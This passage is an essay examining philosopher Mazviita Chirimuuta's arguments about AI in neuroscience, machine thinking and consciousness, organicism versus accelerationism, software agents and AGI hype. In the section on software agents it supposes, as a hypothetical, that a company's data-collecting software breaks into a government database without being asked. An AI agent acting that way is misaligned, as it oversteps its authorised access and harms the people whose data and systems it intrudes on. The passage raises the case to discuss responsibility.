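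Chirimuuta argued that without God, scientists lose this reason for confidence. If human minds evolved, they need only be good enough for survival, and there is no particular reason to expect them to understand everything. Friedrich Nietzsche had noticed that scientists' devotion to truth for its own sake owed a good deal to Christianity. He thought science was a way of gaining power over things, and so a kind of technology. Chirimuuta sees deep learning as pushing science in that direction. Researchers now use foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge datasets, to predict how neurons will respond, to imitate people in psychology experiments and to predict disease from recordings of sleep. She thinks that if they stop trying to understand what they predict, they are doing engineering.

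Scientists could have other reasons to hold this belief, even if this history explains where it came from. The success of physics since Galileo is some reason to expect at least part of nature to be intelligible. Scientists also don't need to believe that all of it is. In 2020 Chirimuuta recalled Tolhurst's conviction that a scientist should see how far the simplest models could go. A researcher can do that without knowing in advance that those models will fully succeed.

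Edward Harcourt, who chaired the discussion, raised a similar doubt about naturalism, the view that nothing supernatural exists. He asked why a naturalist could not accept that some natural things are beyond explanation. Chirimuuta replied that when people call something supernatural, part of what they mean is that science could never make sense of it. She may be right about how people use the word, but Harcourt's position still seems consistent, because a cell could be made of only ordinary matter and still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

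Harcourt also pointed out that people understand each other well enough without neuroscience, as when we know that someone dodged a ball because she saw it coming. Chirimuuta agreed, calling herself a pluralist about understanding. She said her conclusions about mathematical models did not extend to everyday life or to what readers learn about people from literature.

An audience member asked whether the problem was inherent to AI or only to the way engineers build it now. Chirimuuta said current design was not the only cause. Deep networks are very good at finding patterns that involve many variables at once, whereas people lose track well before ten. Brain diseases may have many small causes that differ from one patient to another. She cited the neuroscientist Nicole Rust's criticism of researchers who look for a single cause and follow its effects like a row of dominoes. On her account,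 the difficulty comes from biology and the limits of human minds, and AI has only made it easier to see.

She told another questioner that she had given "something of a one-sided picture". She said that some researchers are more hopeful about working out how networks reach their answers, and that a network that predicts well could lead scientists to hypotheses they would not otherwise have considered.

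Prediction has limits too. In the 2024 episode of Brain Inspired, Chirimuuta brought up David Hume's problem of induction. Past experience is a guide to the future only if nature stays the same in the relevant ways, and past experience cannot prove that it will. This is a practical problem for anyone studying brains, because brains are always changing. In 2026 she called AI "a very impressive induction machine", whose predictions can fail when the future differs from the past. The drop from nearly 90% to 54% in the MIT experiment shows a related problem, since the generated pictures were unlike those the network had trained on. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a network that trained on simulated orbits and could predict the movements of planets, but did not discover the laws behind them. Knowing the laws would help predict orbits unlike any in the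 data.

### Compact models, weather forecasts and a mathematical discovery

Recent work suggests that the trade-off may be less permanent than Chirimuuta expected. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues published compact deep-network models of the visual cortex in *Nature* on 25 February 2026, Diamond reported for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Cowley wanted a model of V4 neurons that his team could understand, according to The Public's Radio's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*. The team compressed a large model trained on macaque data into a much smaller one. One result was a dot detector simple enough to draw as a diagram, a feature Chirimuuta said the older models had and networks lacked. Cowley's co-author Smith said in ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* that the models were both predictive and interpretable.

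In her 2020 paper, Chirimuuta expected networks to become easier to interpret but to remain harder to understand than formulas written by people. A compact model could still fit that prediction. But it weakens her argument that accurate models of these cells have to be too complicated to follow, because much of the large network's complexity turned out to be unnecessary for some cells. It is also an example of the hopeful possibility she mentioned in her lecture, that researchers could use an opaque model to find a simpler one. The compression works for single neurons and small groups, but nobody yet knows whether it will work for the millions of varied cells in the cortex. A brain could also be too complicated to understand even if each of its cells had a simple model.

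In weather forecasting, prediction is valuable in its own right. Chirimuuta said in 2026 that better forecasts, including those from Google DeepMind, were unquestionably useful. People deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane need to know where it will go, and they don't need the forecasting model to be intelligible. Meteorologists also don't forget the physics of storms when they start using a neural network. One model may have to sacrifice intelligibility for accuracy, but a science can keep several models for different purposes. Her worry about science turning into engineering applies only if researchers stop working on models that explain.

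AI can also produce results that people can study directly. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map could then reverse it everywhere.

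The counterexample, which Baez (2026) wrote out in a post, has three formulas:

*F*₁ = *y*²(3*xy* + 4)(*xy* + 1) + *z*(*xy* + 1)³

*F*₂ = 3*xy*²(3*xy* + 4) + 3*xz*(*xy* + 1)² + *y*

*F*₃ = 2*x* − *x*³*z* − 3*x*²*y*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the condition. But *F* sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can reverse it. A reader can check the three points by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

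The three formulas are not opaque, even though the model that helped find the counterexample is as opaque as any other large network. When a network predicts a neuron's responses, however, the network is itself the scientists' account of the neuron, and if they can't understand it they have nothing simpler to study. The mathematical result therefore doesn't count against Chirimuuta's trade-off, which concerns models of complicated natural systems. Still, mathematicians can check that the counterexample is right without understanding it. The day after the announcement, Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post of about 2,400 words on his blog What's new, to help them make sense of the result.

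## Whether machines can think, act for themselves or be conscious

In the abstract of her 2023 talk at Umeå, Chirimuuta traced the belief that AGI is possible to a philosophy of mind in which life and intelligence have no inherent connection. On that view, a computer that is not alive could in principle have every mental ability a person has. She linked the view to seventeenth-century mechanistic science, and she doubts that it is correct.

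She doubts that machines can think, be conscious or act for themselves, and her argument for each is different. A being could have one of these capacities without another. For example, some of the biologists she discusses believe that a bacterium acts for itself but is not conscious.

### Thinking and the biology of cells

An artificial neural network resembles a brain mainly in its wiring, meaning which units connect and how strongly. In the 2024 episode of Brain Inspired, Chirimuuta said that researchers who use these networks to explain the mind assume that only the wiring matters for cognition. She no longer believes this, partly because of research on basal cognition, the study of simple, cognition-like processes in living things, including single cells. Cells send electrical signals while an embryo develops, and biologists have found it useful to describe this and other routine work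 of staying alive in almost psychological terms. She finds it implausible that, if such processes are common throughout the body, the ones inside neurons contribute nothing to thinking. She expected the likeness between networks and brains to remain superficial.

This makes her view plausible but does not establish it. A liver cell may process information to keep itself going without helping the animal think, and the same could be true of much that happens inside a neuron. Depriving a neuron of energy disrupts thought, but perhaps only because it changes when the cell spikes. A modeller could add that effect to a network as one more number. To support her argument, Chirimuuta needs cases in which the biology matters in a way that no such number could capture.

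Middlebrooks said that people had got a long way with the abstract approach, and wondered what was left for life processes to explain. He added that a computationalist might define cognition by its results, as choosing the right thing. By that definition, an AI model that helps to disprove a mathematical conjecture is thinking, whatever it is made of. Chirimuuta uses "thinking" to mean something that living things do as part of staying alive, so correct answers alone would not persuade her that a machine thinks. The disagreement is partly about what the word means, but there is also a factual question of whether a machine without a metabolism would be unable to do something that thinking creatures can do. Chirimuuta did not name any such task in the interview.

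Language models came up in the January 2026 Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Abstraction & Idealization*. According to the host's description, Chirimuuta argued that human cognition is so bound up with sensing, moving and being alive that these cannot simply be abstracted away. The host presented this as a reason to doubt that a language model without a body truly understands anything. It better supports the view that such a model does not understand as people do, since a claim about human cognition does not rule out other ways of understanding.

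### The robot that copies an organism

If what machines lack is biology, an engineer could try to add it. Middlebrooks asked about the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. Chirimuuta answered that every model has to leave something out, and that a model of a neuron with nothing left out would just be a neuron. How much detail to include depends on the purpose. She mentioned Tara Mahfoud, a researcher in science and technology studies who did fieldwork at the Human Brain Project, another large simulation effort. Experimentalists there thought the models were much too simple, because the models treated different organisms and laboratories as identical. Other computational neuroscientists thought the same models were needlessly detailed.

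Middlebrooks then asked Chirimuuta to imagine a robot with a complete artificial brain that moved around in the world and passed an embodied Turing test, so that nobody could tell its behavior from a living creature's. If engineers kept making it more lifelike, he asked, would the last missing detail be what separated it from a thinking being, or would it at some point be close enough to count as alive? He told her he was trying to make her uncomfortable and leave her no easy way out.

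Chirimuuta asked whether the robot would feed itself, have its own motivations and goals, and constantly work against entropy, the tendency of ordered things to become disordered. A living thing has to take in energy and maintain the boundary between its body and its surroundings, or it falls apart. If an artifact had to meet the same challenges, she said, she saw no reason in principle not to consider it as close as possible to evolved life. She later added that a sufficiently lifelike artifact could be conscious. But current robots copy some features of cognition without having to maintain themselves, which she called "clever mimicry".

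A cell that runs out of energy soon breaks down, and even a well-fed one is always replacing its own parts. A robot vacuum cleaner may seem to look after itself when it returns to its charger, but it can sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and start again when someone plugs it in. A better program would not make it need energy and constant rebuilding to stay intact, as a cell does.

In 2020 Chirimuuta doubted that anything not made of ordinary living cells could match the adaptive intelligence of living things. By 2024 she allowed that an artifact might, if it had to keep itself in existence, which means that living cells are not strictly necessary. She can still reject computationalism, because running a program is not enough for self-maintenance. A simulated metabolism supplies no energy to the computer that simulates it. But she can no longer object to artificial minds as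 such, and she would need to say how much self-maintenance is enough, since an engineer could build a robot that repaired some of its parts and bought others.

### Two arguments about consciousness

In 2020, Chirimuuta gave a talk to the Scots Philosophical Association, *Your brain is like a computer, and so*, whose full title mentions limits to the computational explanation of sentience, the capacity to feel. She explained one such limit to Middlebrooks in 2024. Computationalists try to explain the mind by what brains and computers have in common. She said that nobody has any reason to think computing systems are conscious, so a theory that looks only at what brains share with them will miss whatever makes brains conscious.

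Even if this is right, it shows only that one kind of theory cannot explain consciousness. A machine could be conscious because of some property the theory ignores. The argument also relies on the assumption that computers are not conscious, so it cannot prove this to someone who suspects a particular AI system is conscious.

A computationalist could also reply that ordinary computers may lack consciousness because they run the wrong programs, just as a computer running a spreadsheet does not play chess. Even if brains and desktop computers both compute, brains may compute things that desktop computers do not.

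In the same interview, Chirimuuta said that people can also learn about minds from their own mental life and from dealing with other people. She thinks these ways of learning complement science, even though they lack its prestige. They are harder to apply to AI. Nobody can introspect on a chatbot's behalf, and talking with one can feel like talking with a person because engineers trained it on text that people wrote.

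She has since made a more direct case against conscious software. *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (Chirimuuta, 2026), the abstract of a conference keynote, describes computational functionalism as the dominant position in discussions of AI consciousness. This is the view that consciousness is essentially a kind of computation, and so does not need any one kind of physical material. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness is essentially a property of some living organisms. The philosopher Ned Block sees the dispute as being about whether consciousness depends on a computational role or on the material that fills it. For example, a doorstop's role is to hold a door open, and either wood or rubber can fill that role.

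Chirimuuta does not accept this way of dividing the question. She argues that in conscious living beings the role and the material are so closely related that nobody could separate the role and reproduce it in another material. A neuron's membrane, for example, carries the cell's electrical signals and also holds the cell together. She grants that the neuroscience is not settled, but she thinks energy efficiency is already enough to rule out the medium independence of brain processes, because processing that depends on its medium uses less energy.

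The reasoning is presumably that medium independence takes a lot of energy. A digital chip uses energy to keep its signals clearly high or clearly low, so that small physical variations do not turn a 1 into a 0. A system that uses the quirks of its material can save some of that energy. Animals must get all their energy from food, so one would expect evolution to have favoured the arrangement that needs less of it.

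The efficiency of brains is a good reason to expect that they make use of their own chemistry and physics. It less clearly rules out medium independence, because evolution does not always produce the most efficient design. Even if brain processes do depend on their material, a machine might achieve the same result using more energy, as a helicopter does when it hovers like a hummingbird. To exclude conscious software, Chirimuuta has to show that consciousness is unlike hovering in this respect, which requires more than evidence that brains are efficient.

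Engineers could also make machines more like brains in this respect. On The HPS Podcast in late 2025, Chirimuuta discussed energy efficiency as a new way for AI research to take inspiration from biology. A chip that saved energy by using its physical structure would not be medium independent either, so her argument would count less against it than against software that can run on any suitable computer.

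### Organicists and accelerationists

In her January 2026 lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, Chirimuuta presented the dispute about AI as part of a larger dispute among biologists about what life is. The people she calls accelerationists treat organisms as machines and intelligence as computation. Many of them are interested in synthetic biology, in which engineers design new forms of life, sometimes by mixing the genomes of unrelated species. If a body is a machine, someone could in principle keep replacing its parts forever. Some accelerationists therefore hope for immortality, and some expect intelligence to continue without biology.

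The organicists think that organisms differ fundamentally from machines because they are autopoietic, or self-producing. A carpenter makes a table, but an embryo, even inside its mother, in some sense makes itself. Some things are good or bad for an organism because it can die, whereas a machine only breaks down. Organicists believe that value entered the universe this way, with the first living things. They explain agency similarly, and the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell, whom Chirimuuta quoted, regards it as the defining characteristic of life. Even a bacterium has a membrane that separates internal causes from external ones, and organicists consider an action free when its cause is internal.

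Organicists have used this theory to argue that non-living machines will not be genuinely intelligent. Their argument relies on the frame problem, which is how to tell which of countless facts are relevant. Someone crossing a road needs to notice an approaching lorry and can ignore the number of leaves on a tree. For a living thing, whatever affects its survival and flourishing is relevant. On this view, current AI does not really solve the problem, because people engineer it and what they want determines what counts as relevant.

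Language models are often good at picking out the relevant part of a long document, so the organicists' objection has to be that the machine's standard of relevance is not its own. An answer Chirimuuta gave after the lecture makes that objection harder to defend. An audience member pointed out that people have bred chickens to suit human needs, and asked where autonomy begins. She replied that, on the autopoietic theory, a chick from a domesticated hen is still autonomous, regardless of how its ancestors came to be the way they are. If so, something can serve human wants and still have standards of its own. The difference between the chick and the language model has to be that the chick keeps itself alive, which was also her test for Middlebrooks's robot.

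She also criticized the organicists. Their models usually describe a single cell, which sets its own boundary and pursues its own good, but much of biology is about organisms that depend on each other, and people live by shared norms. Individuals are also not very good at keeping to their own values. She cited the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which people drift away from the values they consciously want to pursue. A theory that begins with a bacterium is still far from explaining human thought, which weakens any quick inference from what a cell needs to what an intelligent machine would need.

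The biologist Michael Levin, one of the accelerationists in her account, has accused the other side of lacking humility about engineered things such as robots and language models. Chirimuuta replied that it is conceited to assume that engineers can equal the products of evolution. She said both sides showed conceit and humility, but about different things. She responded similarly to the complaint that organicists project human purposes onto nature, saying that bioengineers who see organisms as machines project human methods of design onto it.

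Her replies weaken the accusation of conceit, but they don't show who is right, since a conceited person can be correct about language models. It matters more that Levin is a leading researcher on basal cognition, and that he and Chirimuuta draw opposite lessons from similar findings. If single cells do something like thinking, she concludes that being alive matters to thought. Someone in Levin's camp can conclude instead that thought does not require a brain, and question whether it requires a cell.

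Chirimuuta suspects that evidence alone will not settle the matter, because the camps also have different attitudes to death. She called the dream of uploading one's mind to a computer a secular replacement for going to heaven. She also drew on Georges Canguilhem, a twentieth-century historian and philosopher of biology, who thought that biologists cannot study life from a neutral position because they are alive themselves. She said her lecture was not meant to judge between the two approaches.

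### Software agents

In the discussion afterwards, an audience member asked Chirimuuta whether agency might emerge when many language models work together. AI companies use the word "agent" for software that carries out a series of steps on a user's behalf. Chirimuuta called this "a good marketing ploy" and said the word belongs in scare quotes. In her view, the agent is the human who programmed the software. She accepted that AI systems learn to do things their designers did not build in, but did not think this made them autonomous, because many complex systems behave unpredictably without being alike in other ways.

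She is right that unpredictability is not enough for autonomy. The weather is unpredictable, and nobody thinks it acts for itself. But when she denied that software has autonomy "in that biological sense", she was using the organicists' sense, which an accelerationist would not accept as the test. She declined to judge between the two theories of life, which is hard to reconcile with using one of them to decide what counts as an agent.

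Software could do harm without being an agent in Chirimuuta's sense. For example, a company's software, told to collect health statistics, could break into a government database without being asked. This would require access to computers and the ability to take a series of steps without someone approving each one, but not a metabolism or a good of its own.

Chirimuuta was answering a question about autonomy, not safety, and her answer doesn't imply that such software is harmless. Her claim that the programmer is the agent bears more on responsibility, but it is too simple for a case like this one, because nobody at the company would have decided that the software should enter the database. The company might still be responsible, as a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite even though any organicist would count the dog as an agent. Courts and governments can therefore decide who should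 answer for an AI agent's behaviour without first deciding whether the agent has a will.

### The pursuit of AGI

Chirimuuta also said that much of the industry's motivation for building AGI has a "quasi-religious fervor" about it. People imagine that a superintelligence will answer every question, solve every problem, take humanity to other planets and make people immortal. Believers have hoped for these things from an all-powerful God, and she thought that some atheists in the industry were filling a gap that God had left. She concluded that the pursuit is "not exactly rational". This may well describe some people's motives, but whether AGI is possible is a separate question, since people can want something for religious reasons and still succeed in building it.

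Chirimuuta had heard a sociologist of science at Edinburgh speak the day before about the construction of ever larger data centres. She reported from that talk that companies were building them for diminishing returns in the power of their models.

AI models improved quickly in the years before her lecture. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, on tasks that mostly involve software. For the best model at that time, it was about an hour.

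However, METR's figures measure what models can do, and a claim about returns also depends on what went into building them. Companies used more computing power during those years, but engineers also improved the algorithms, which can make a model more capable without making it larger. The sociologist could therefore be right that size alone brings less improvement than it used to, but that would not mean AI was levelling off.

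### Chatbots, curiosity and control

Chirimuuta's worries about products already in use do not depend on whether machines can think. She had read a news report about secondary-school pupils asking ChatGPT questions they would once have had to research. She said that a child who believes a machine already has all the answers may see no point in finding things out. An audience member had suggested that people will always keep asking new questions. Chirimuuta was less confident, because today's adults developed their curiosity in a culture without these tools, and it may not be a stable human trait. A news report is weak evidence for such a large change, but a pupil's loss of interest would be easy to miss if their homework kept improving.

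Chirimuuta objected to the environmental impact of building AI, especially when people use it as a toy for things they could do with a little more effort, by using their own creativity or making friends with someone who has the skill they lack. She did not want everyone to throw AI away as if it were poison, but she said that she was "still not seeing a massive use case". Earlier in the same discussion, she had called better weather forecasts unquestionably useful, so her complaint makes most sense as one about everyday chatbots and image generators rather than AI in general.

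Her last worry was that societies lack the democratic mechanisms to make decisions about technology collectively, which she thought may be why people feel powerless. As a parent she can limit her children's use of technology, but their schools tell her that technology is the future and that children need plenty of exposure to it. She recommended that individuals and groups learn enough technical skills to choose their tools and not always depend on the biggest companies, and that they try different forms of local organisation.
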